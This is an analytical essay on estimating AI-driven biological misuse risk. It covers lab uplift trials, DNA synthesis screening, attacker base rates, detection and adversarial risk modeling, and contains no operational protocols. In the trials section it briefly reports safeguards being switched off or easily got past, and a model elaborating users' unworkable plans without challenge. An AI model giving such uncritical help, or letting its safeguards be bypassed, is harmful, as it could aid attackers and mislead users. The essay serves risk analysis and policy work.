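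Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out how to complete five tasks and choose suitable materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

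The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together made up the core of the work. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

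The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters guessed 12% and 27% for the same two groups, which was also far too high. Because success was so rare, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not prove that the models gave no help.

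Several other results suggest that the models did help a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although no single difference was statistically significant. On one routine task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

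The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate makes better use of the data than the count of people who finished, but they devised the analysis only after the low completion rates were apparent, and the range still includes 1, which would mean no effect. The uplift therefore seems modest and uncertain.

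Both sides of the tacit-knowledge dispute can find support in these results. More than half of the internet group managed, without a teacher, a task that the organizers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. That fits the view that basic skills are easier to learn than critics suppose. But very few participants completed the whole core sequence, even though they did not have to join its parts into one continuous project.

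### Why computer and laboratory results diverge

The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 were not expected to match, because the first concerns correct answers and the second concerns completed tasks. Still, the difference is large enough to need explaining.

Experts write benchmark questions, and they already know which details matter and what to call them. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason benchmarks overstate how useful models are to beginners. Some participants also made little use of what the models could do; for example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models most did no better on the one task where this could be checked, so more use alone would probably not have solved the problem.

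Text may also be a poor way to teach some skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Someone who gets nine out of ten steps right scores 90% on a test that marks each step separately, but if all ten steps are necessary, the same performance in a laboratory produces nothing. A model can therefore raise test scores substantially while barely changing how many people finish the laboratory work.

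Bad advice from the models explains part of the gap, along with participants' poor hands-on skills. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting the hands-on work. According to the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly went on to complete the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main bottleneck.

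According to the notebooks, many of those 56 people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, instead of the 21% implied by the original count. Much of the apparent lack of skill was a planning error, often caused by a model's incorrect advice.

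Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate because they cannot tell whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose well may have been more careful workers in general. Whether failures came from poor choices or poor bench skills matters for forecasting, because better models can readily correct bad advice, while a lack of hands-on skill may persist however good the advice becomes.

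Laboratory results are sometimes better than computer results. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, included a test in which a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot. All three real experiments succeeded, a better record than the model had achieved in simulation. This was probably because the researchers showed the model its error messages until the instructions ran, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. Real-world feedback can correct a model if a person or machine passes it on.

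### From mid-2025 models to current ones

The null result from 2025, a finding of no significant difference, is evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time among beginners with a few hours of training in how to use them. It is much weaker evidence about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded requests better, so one obstacle has become smaller. A new trial would be needed to show whether more beginners would now finish the work, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that it could find greater uplift.

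Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted similarly said that testing in general lags behind what the newest models can do. An eight-week trial takes months to prepare and analyze, during which developers may release several new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 before participants in the Active Site trial had finished.

Developers' own exercises are smaller but more up to date. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a demanding laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. A control group of six, who had only the internet,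 did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

The model improved the plans, but nobody produced a complete one, and even the best contained two fatal errors. Each fatal error acts like a zero in a product, so a plan with four is no more likely to work than a plan with six, unless somebody finds and corrects the errors. Reducing the number of fatal errors may therefore not affect the chance of success until the count gets close to zero, and then it may affect it a great deal.

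The groups were also too small for fine comparisons. People using the even older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, about one fewer than people using its successor, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. A gap of one or two errors is therefore weak evidence that one model helps more than another. Anthropic also warned that even a perfect written plan would leave a significant gap between protocol and execution.

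In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop an imaginary catastrophic scenario. The graders judged none of the plans to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This kind of help may be worse than none for a beginner who can't recognize a bad idea.

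In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, worked on a defensive problem in agriculture. Two of the biologists were specialists in the field. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure. Five teams are far too few to establish much, and none worked without AI for comparison. Still, the result suggests that a model can supply a good deal of specialist knowledge to trained scientists.

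AI models may not help everyone equally. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In the same round of testing, the company's science fellows produced plans that reviewers considered only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the details. Several of these results suggest that trained people can get more out of current models than beginners can, the opposite of what we would expect if AI brought everyone up to the same level.

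The newest results come from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, quotes Anthropic's account of two research exercises with 16 participants each. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants believed they couldn't have done the task in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment."

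The time savings are estimates, since no group did the work without AI. They probably reflect a real increase in speed, which matters because a faster worker can make more attempts. Mowshowitz agrees that this model is unlikely to have crossed a dangerous line, but doubts that exercises like this would give advance warning of a model that did. That worry seems reasonable, because if only a few errors of judgment keep the plans from working, a modest improvement in judgment could matter more than all the earlier gains in knowledge.

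### Automated laboratories

Machines might make some hands-on skill unnecessary, whether or not a model can teach it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the equipment that carries them out. Using such a laboratory takes less practical expertise than doing the same work by hand.

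AutoDNA still required human expertise. People built and configured it, prepared and replenished its supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations covered a narrow range of work and did not involve cells or animals. As Turner points out, they neither show that a beginner could do anything dangerous nor measure how much help a beginner would get.

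*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, with harmless organisms as stand-ins. A simulation leaves out broken equipment and bad samples, so it is better evidence about planning than about execution. But if automated laboratories become common, analysts could no longer assume that hands-on skill limits every user, and access to the equipment might become the main limit instead.

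### What the trials leave out

The participants in the Active Site trial worked legally in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, so they didn't have to set one up, obtain materials or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the tasks and separated them from one another. For these reasons, they warn against concluding that the participants could have completed a whole project by themselves.

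Other differences favor an attacker. Someone planning an attack might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, more motivation than a participant paid by the hour, and help from friends or colleagues, which the trial prohibited. They might also already have scientific training. Real success rates could be higher or lower than those in the trial, depending on the attacker, but for an isolated beginner, the obstacles the trial left out seem likely to matter more than the advantages it left out.

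The models were also easier to misuse than ordinary ones. Hong and colleagues switched off the biological filters, and Anthropic generally used versions trained without safeguards. This makes sense for measuring capability, but an attacker would have to find a similar model or get past the protections on an ordinary one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards.

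In terms of the risk equation, a laboratory trial estimates the chance of completing certain steps, given that the attacker already has a laboratory and materials and nobody has intervened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* suggests how much the other factors may matter. Its forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it makes sense if most people who could do the laboratory work would still lack the materials, opportunity or wish to cause harm.

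## Materials, equipment and the chance of being stopped

Laboratory trials leave out the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment and the risk of being caught. Righetti accounts for these obstacles with a separate factor, the share of people able to do the laboratory work under ideal conditions who would also succeed in the real world. Separating this factor from laboratory skill allows for the possibility that AI helps more with one kind of difficulty than the other.

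### Why evaluators hold these factors fixed

Evaluations don't test whether an attacker could get materials or avoid being stopped, mainly for practical reasons. An evaluator can ask volunteers to carry out a harmless procedure, but can't ask them to acquire dangerous materials or hide from the police. Developers also don't control what suppliers check or how investigators work, and neither changes on the day a model is released. If two models are released a few months apart, it is reasonable to assume an attacker would face the same suppliers and police with either one.

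The assumption that this factor stays constant is much weaker over several years. A government may change what suppliers have to check, and AI may help attackers plan or help the authorities notice them. The factor can change even when AI has no effect on suppliers or police, because a model that helps with laboratory work changes which people get far enough to face the other obstacles.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 50 experts, warns that impressive answers from a model may not translate into real-world ability, particularly where people also need equipment and materials. It also warns against assuming that today's bottlenecks will reliably hold.

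### Counts of past attempts

Righetti estimates the baseline from reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to the one in question to be a rough guide. The closest match is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, which records terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Attempts counted | Attempts | Successful acquisitions | Share |
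|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Involving biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| By individuals, involving biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

The last row fits an individual attacker best, but it has the fewest cases. Even if those 48 attempts were a random sample of all such attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 34%.

The attempts in the database are not a random sample, because successes are easier to observe than failures. If one failed attempt went unrecorded for every failure in the database, the overall success rate would be 29% instead of 45%. Righetti also mentions a bias in the other direction, since many of the recorded attempts involved closely monitored substances, and general biological equipment may be easier to get.

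An older count by Carus (2001) gives a much higher figure. Of 14 twentieth-century cases in which terrorists took an interest in biological weapons, eight (57%) ended in acquisition. Righetti expects this to be an overestimate. With only 14 cases, a few forgotten failures would change the result a great deal, and it isn't obvious how serious an interest must be to count as an attempt.

All these figures describe acquisition, not harm. For a rough idea of what happens later, Righetti uses the Global Terrorism Database, in which about 25% of attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States killed at least one person. If most of the attackers meant to kill, many planned badly, but some attackers aim at property or publicity, so an attack that kills nobody may have gone as they intended.

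### Leaked plans and time before arrest

Righetti cites three studies of how often lone attackers reveal their plans, which provide some indirect evidence about detection. Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that 26% divulged specific intentions, and Ellis and colleagues (2016) found that 21% shared some details of the planned attack. Hamm and Spaaij (2015) reported 76%, but they counted any kind of leakage, which could include much vaguer remarks.

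Righetti treats a specific leak as a sign that the attacker would fail, which implies that at most 74% to 80% would succeed. This is a strong assumption because a friend who hears about a plan may not believe it or may not report it, so some people who leak still carry out their attacks. The studies also cover only attackers whom researchers know about, and a person who talks is more likely to become known.

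Lone attackers studied by Smith and colleagues (2015) went an average of 1,900 days, or about five years, between their first preparatory act and arrest, and 80% went more than a year. Members of terrorist groups averaged 370 days, and half went more than a year.

Righetti points out that nobody knows how much illegal activity took place during those years, so these figures don't establish that detection is a weak barrier, though they seem to suggest it. Someone who made one preparation and then did nothing for four years gave the police little to find. Biological work might attract more or less attention than that. The data also leave out anyone who was never arrested, including those who lost interest.

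Righetti's readings of these sources range from around 10% to around 80%. That range is too wide to give a single estimate, so an analyst has to decide which source most resembles the scenario. Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought the practical obstacles were considerably easier to overcome than the laboratory work, though they stressed that many lone attackers are incompetent and prone to mistakes.

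### Why skill links the barriers

These reference classes cover terrorists in general, but the risk model requires the success rate among those who have already managed the technical work. Several reviewers of Righetti's draft pointed out that such people are probably unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely to overcome the other obstacles too.

In the notation of probability, the chance of succeeding at both is

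P(technical and practical success) = P(technical success) × P(practical success, given technical success)

Using the general population's success rate for the last term makes the total too low if the same people tend to succeed at both. Correcting this makes little difference if technical success is mostly luck.

Suppose that 50 experienced bicycle thieves each have a 0.8 chance of cutting a lock and a 0.8 chance of escaping afterwards, and 50 beginners have a 0.2 chance of each. The average chance across the whole group is 0.5 at each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25 expected thefts. The correct expected number is 34, with experienced thieves committing 32 of them. Among those who cut the lock, the average chance of escape is 0.68.

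Suppose that a better bolt cutter makes beginners as good at cutting locks as experienced thieves. Eighty thieves get through the lock instead of 50, but many of the newcomers are bad at escaping, so the expected number of thefts rises only to 40. The chance of escape among those who cut the lock falls from 0.68 to 0.5, although no thief has become worse at escaping. An analyst who assumed it was still 0.68 would predict 54 thefts.

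The same thing could happen with AI. If a model coaches many more beginners through laboratory work, the people who reach the later obstacles will be less capable on average than those who would have reached them unaided. Holding the practical success rate fixed would then overstate the uplift. Righetti reduces this problem by making separate estimates for people with biology doctorates, science graduates and everyone else, but abilities still vary a lot within each group. Righetti raises the estimates by judgment instead of modeling the correlation formally, which keeps the model simple but makes the size of the adjustment hard to check.

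### Synthesis screening and the law

Governments can also change the practical barriers directly, for example through screening of synthetic DNA orders. Many biologists buy custom-made DNA from companies, and screening means checking the order and the customer's identity before supplying it. Similar checks can apply to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed that they could build a virus chemically and private companies started looking for ways to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s, DNA companies had screening software they could choose to use. In April 2024, the White House made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal funding for the life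 sciences. A May 2025 executive order then told agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office.

The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must have their orders screened, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy is being phased in and takes full effect in October 2027.

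The biggest change may be independent verification. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions, explains that the old system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. Under the new system, NIST will set standards and verify the screeners, and the health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers. Independent tests could also give risk analysts better evidence for their estimates than a supplier's assurance.

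The requirement depends on federal funding, so it doesn't bind privately funded buyers, and a future administration could revise it. Only Congress can extend it to all buyers and make it lasting. Bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to combine them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every provider selling to American customers to conduct screening, with audits and adversarial testing.

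The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law, alongside leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would operate, but that isn't a reason to reject it.

The European Union is still working on its rules. The proposed Biotech Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It would also set up an advisory group to monitor biological risks, including those from AI. But biosecurity is only one part of a large bill, which the European Parliament's summary, *European Biotech Act*, presents mainly as a way to make European biotechnology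 more competitive. Unrelated disputes can therefore delay the screening rules. Ministers agreed on an accompanying directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) described a continuing disagreement about protection for drug companies.

In Britain, screening remains voluntary. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, dated October 2024, is meant to prevent deliberate and accidental misuse without obstructing legitimate work. *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), published in the Singaporean newspaper Berita Harian in August 2026, describes British plans for tighter control of AI in gene synthesis. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene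 Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026) adds that the government was considering a law that would require customer checks and reports of suspicious activity.

The three approaches match the options compared in RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and mandatory regulation. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt screening without a treaty if the United States made it a condition of selling to its market.

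Physical barriers affect how much risk AI adds, as the number of attempts does. If a guard at the railway station halves every thief's chance of riding away, the better bolt cutter adds $5,000 to the yearly loss instead of $10,000. A control on materials also applies whichever model an attacker used, including an open model that its developer can't withdraw. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought safeguards outside the model were currently the most actionable, partly because people can switch between AI tools.

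Because the rules are changing, an estimate of US risk for 2028 should not simply reuse a 2025 figure for supplier checks, even for the same AI model.

### How AI could weaken the barriers

A model could help an attacker organize a project, anticipate practical problems and avoid mistakes. Righetti says developers should test for this kind of help, and suggests asking a panel of experts whether AI helps people produce satisfactory plans. The published trials of attack planning suggest that newer models improve written plans, but they don't measure what happens when an attacker has to deal with real suppliers or investigators. There is very little evidence about how much a better plan would lower an attacker's chance of being stopped.

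Using AI may also expose an attacker. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and could alert the authorities, who would not have this source of warning if the same person had worked from books. How often attackers are exposed this way would depend on how well developers detect misuse and what they do about it.

Biological design tools might also make screening itself less reliable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one response to this concern. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which puts a watermark, or hidden identifying signal, into AI-generated protein designs without impairing how the proteins work. It is meant to give DNA providers more confidence that what they make is safe. So far it is a proof of concept, which shows that the technique can work but not how much it would reduce risk.

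### How AI could strengthen them

AI could help defenders sort through more data than people can read, and could help them tell real threats from harmless events. The second task may be more important. The US government's BioWatch program, which tries to detect the release of biological agents in cities, has struggled with false alarms, often from naturally occurring microbes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these alarms undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

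False alarms are a problem for any system that looks for something rare. Suppose 10,000 people leave a station with a bicycle, and ten of them are thieves. A camera that spots nine of the thieves but also flags 1% of everyone else will produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The guards will soon start ignoring the alarms. If better software cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the camera still spots nine thieves, but nearly half of its alarms are now correct. AI could strengthen detection in the same way, even if it never found a threat that the older system would have missed.

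Governments have begun to pay for this kind of work. The US Defense Department has announced an AI-driven program to detect and identify biological threats earlier. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, included a new approach to biosurveillance, the routine monitoring of biological threats. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. According to Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026), the lab is meant to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and its funders include OpenAI and Anthropic.

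These announcements are evidence only of effort. To include a defensive benefit in a risk model, an analyst would need to know how many more real threats a system catches, how many false alarms it produces and how quickly people act on correct alarms. NIST's planned tests of screeners should provide some of this information for DNA orders, but there is no comparable way to test how often the police would find a lone attacker in time.

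## How many people try: intent and attacker base rates

No test of a model can measure how many people will attempt an attack. Analysts have to estimate that number from past cases, which are very few for the rarest kinds of attack.

Almost all the specialists Righetti interviewed agreed that wanting to start an epidemic is exceptionally rare, though several thought an attempt was plausible as a "once-in-a-generation" event. Such phrases are hard to turn into numbers. One person in a million and one in a hundred million could both be called exceptionally rare, but the first rate would make the estimated risk 100 times higher.

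### Building a base rate

If a town of 20,000 people has ten bicycle thieves over five years, the base rate is ten per 100,000 person-years, or 100 per million people a year.

Nobody has directly counted the individuals who try to start an epidemic. Righetti therefore uses several reference classes, each resembling such an attempt in a different way. The closest is people who have pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of them were not trying to start an epidemic, so an analyst has to judge whether each would plausibly have tried if it had been possible. The researcher Rose Hadshar built a database of cases and found about two science graduates who might have tried. Righetti treats this as two events in 30 years, or about 0.01 per million science graduates a year.

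Other kinds of rare violence have better records. Righetti considers mass shootings, serial killings, suicides by pilots and attempts to assassinate American presidents, and thinks that attempts to start an epidemic are probably less than a tenth as common as any of these. But the databases may miss many attempts. Righetti ultimately assumes that attempts to start an epidemic are about as frequent worldwide as publicly listed attempts by Americans to kill their president.

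A third method multiplies the number of people who hold an ideology that might motivate such an attack by the share of people with extreme beliefs who act on them violently. Righetti also surveyed biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters.

| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million people a year | Righetti's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Past pursuit of unconventional weapons | About 0.01 | Rough estimate for science graduates |
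| Other rare violence | About 0.1 | Rough estimate |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey, about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Survey, about people with biology doctorates | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |

The highest figure in the table is five million times the lowest, but this gap overstates the disagreement. Righetti uses the extremes only as bounds and suspects that some survey respondents misunderstood the question. The two rough estimates differ by a factor of ten. But even Righetti's final ranges, which are higher for people with biology doctorates, span a factor of about 100.

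### Why the estimates differ so much

A handful of events is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, even if the records are perfect. If something has happened twice in 30 years, the true average could plausibly be anything from once every four years to once every 120 years. Even 30 years without an event are compatible with an average of one per decade.

The records are also incomplete. Plots that the police stop early or the plotter abandons may never enter a database. American state and local authorities have no general duty to report the ideologically motivated crimes they handle and may prefer to keep some cases quiet. Righetti gives the example of one toxin with only about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists felt strongly that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than 30 times the public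 figure. Nobody outside government can easily check that estimate, and Righetti expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about most other factors.

Attacks also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out half of them. An average over several decades would have been too high before the wave and too low during it. Imitation may also cause waves, as some studies suggest it does for suicides and public shootings. A widely reported biological attack, or even a frightening discovery about a virus, might then prompt several attempts at once. But the publicity around COVID-19 apparently did not make ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

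The disagreement that would be hardest to settle with more data is about which past events are comparable, because each side can find a reference class that supports its view. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible. Many want attention for a cause, which they can get more easily in other ways, and an infectious disease could kill their own supporters. Some people therefore think ordinary bombings are almost no evidence of how many people would try to start an epidemic. Others reply that a few ideologies do favor indiscriminate killing, that a lone attacker has fewer allies to worry about, and that a novel weapon may appeal to attackers because it is shocking.

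### Whether capability changes intent

The argument for treating intent as model-independent is that people become violent for reasons unrelated to software. They have grievances, join movements or suffer personal crises, and a chatbot that explains laboratory work doesn't cause any of these. If the number of would-be attackers depends on politics and psychology, an analyst can estimate it once and use the same number for every model released that year.

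This argument is more convincing about whether people want to cause harm than about whether they attempt a particular kind of attack. Someone who wants to kill many people still has to choose a method, and the chance of success is an obvious consideration. Righetti points out that someone who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance.

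Suppose a bicycle thief has a 10% chance of making $500 on each attempt, for an average of $50, while a pickpocket averages $70. If a better bolt cutter raises the bicycle thief's chance of success to 12%, the average rises to only $60, and pickpockets have no reason to switch. If it raises the chance to 20%, the average is $100, and many pickpockets may switch at once. The number of attempts can therefore stay flat through several improvements and then jump. If earlier tools didn't lead to more attempts, that is only weak evidence that the next one won't.

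If pickpockets switch to stealing bicycles, the drop in pickpocketing partly offsets the additional bicycle thefts, so an analyst who counts only bicycles will overstate the total increase in crime. The same is true if AI leads attackers to switch methods, but the offset may be small if they give up a method that kills a few people for one that could kill thousands.

The historical evidence for this effect is suggestive at best. Several of Righetti's sources attribute terrorists' lack of interest in infectious weapons to the difficulty of making them. Interviewees also named Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to scientists and others for years, as attackers who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible. These are guesses about what people would have done. The FBI's suspect in the deadly letter attacks of 2001 was a researcher who worked with the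 agent used in them. His case shows that expertise and intent can coincide, but one case can't show that expertise made the intent more likely.

The response may also be weaker, because terrorists may avoid complicated plans even when the plans could work. Al-Qaeda's leaders were initially skeptical of using several aircraft on September 11 because of the operation's "scale and complexity". They went ahead anyway, so unfamiliarity delays some attackers without stopping them.

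Analysts usually estimate a base rate by asking whether past attackers would have tried to start an epidemic if it had been possible, so the estimate includes an unstated guess about how intent responds to capability. Counting only people who actually tried avoids the guess, but the count then depends on how difficult such attacks were in the past. Neither figure is the number of people who would try with a particular AI model.

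### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike reactor valves, can also change their behavior in response to the defenses that analysts recommend. Suppose 80% of bicycle thefts at a station happen at the north rack and 20% at the south rack, so the manager posts the only guard at the north rack. The thieves see the guard and move to the south rack, so the estimate is no longer accurate, even though it was correct when the manager made it.

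American analysts have argued about this problem for almost two decades. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the department's 2006 probabilistic assessment. It found unnecessarily complicated models, far more detail than the data could support, and mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also raised a more basic objection to how the department represented terrorists' decisions. The National Academies, the council's parent organization, advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. One option was an exercise in which a team plays the terrorists and tries to win, which also helps show how defenders would respond to each plan.

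The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the department's assessments emphasized vulnerabilities and what attackers might be able to do, but barely considered what was known about their intentions. Such an assessment might help with planning a response, but it couldn't show how worried people should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, called conventional probabilistic analysis of terrorism "unjustified in general". They emphasized that terrorists can look for information and investigate several options before deciding what to do.

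This matters even if the analyst knows exactly how well each option works on average. Suppose thieves can cut 90% of the locks at one rack and 10% at another. An analyst who doesn't know which rack a thief will choose might assume the thief will pick at random, and predict a 50% chance of success. But a thief who has inspected both racks will choose the first and succeed 90% of the time.

Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach against the council's conclusion in 2010. They argued that intelligence agencies constantly observe terrorists' activities, motives and capabilities, and that this information, though incomplete, is among the best available. The task is to turn it into useful inputs and combine it with other models of how terrorists behave. A probability of attack can then express an informed judgment, even though nobody can measure it the way they would measure a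 valve's failure rate.

Brown and Cox, in their answer to Ezell, objected that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. In the example of the two racks, the analyst can't find out which locks are weak by thinking harder about thieves.

This objection is strongest against a fixed probability that an attacker will choose a particular target or method. It is much weaker against an estimate of how often trained people complete a laboratory procedure, because the procedure doesn't change in response to the estimate. The proposed alternative, a model of an intelligent adversary, requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, and it may overestimate attackers if it also assumes they choose well. Righetti notes that many sources describe terrorists as often not very strategic.

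A decision about safeguards depends on some view of what attackers will do, so the difficulty would remain even if analysts stopped using probabilities. A more modest precaution is to check whether a conclusion still holds if attackers switch to the least protected route, which for AI misuse might be a different model or a method that needs no AI.

### Counting attempts in cybercrime

Computer crime provides much more data, because attacks are common and many leave traces in the records of the targeted systems. According to Jackson and colleagues, the best-developed method for quantifying this kind of risk is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It separates how often threats occur from how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses are. The frequency of attempts is therefore a separate input, and for common attacks an analyst can base it on observations.

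Even an accurate count of last year's attacks may be a poor forecast, because the attack rate can change no matter how much data there is. Jackson and colleagues warn that frameworks like FAIR assume human attackers whose characteristics change slowly. These frameworks were not built for AI systems that act as attackers themselves, or for rapid improvements in AI that change which weaknesses people can exploit.

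The definition of an attempt also matters, because the number of attempts and the success rate have to use the same one. If a thief tries 1,000 bicycle locks in one night and opens one of them, an analyst can record 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.1%, or one attempt with a success rate of 100%. Multiplying the two numbers gives one stolen bicycle either way. Multiplying 1,000 attempts by the 100% success rate for the whole night would give 1,000. This mistake is easy to make with computer attacks, because one person's software can try millions of targets.

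### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, were an unusually visible test of how attackers respond to a new opportunity. A security audit had first found one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's developers knew of no way to use that flaw to take over a server and could not agree on how to fix it. The security firm Calif then audited PHP as part of an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working attack, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026).

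The PHP Foundation released fixes on October 21, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. These precautions were costly regardless of what the attackers did next.

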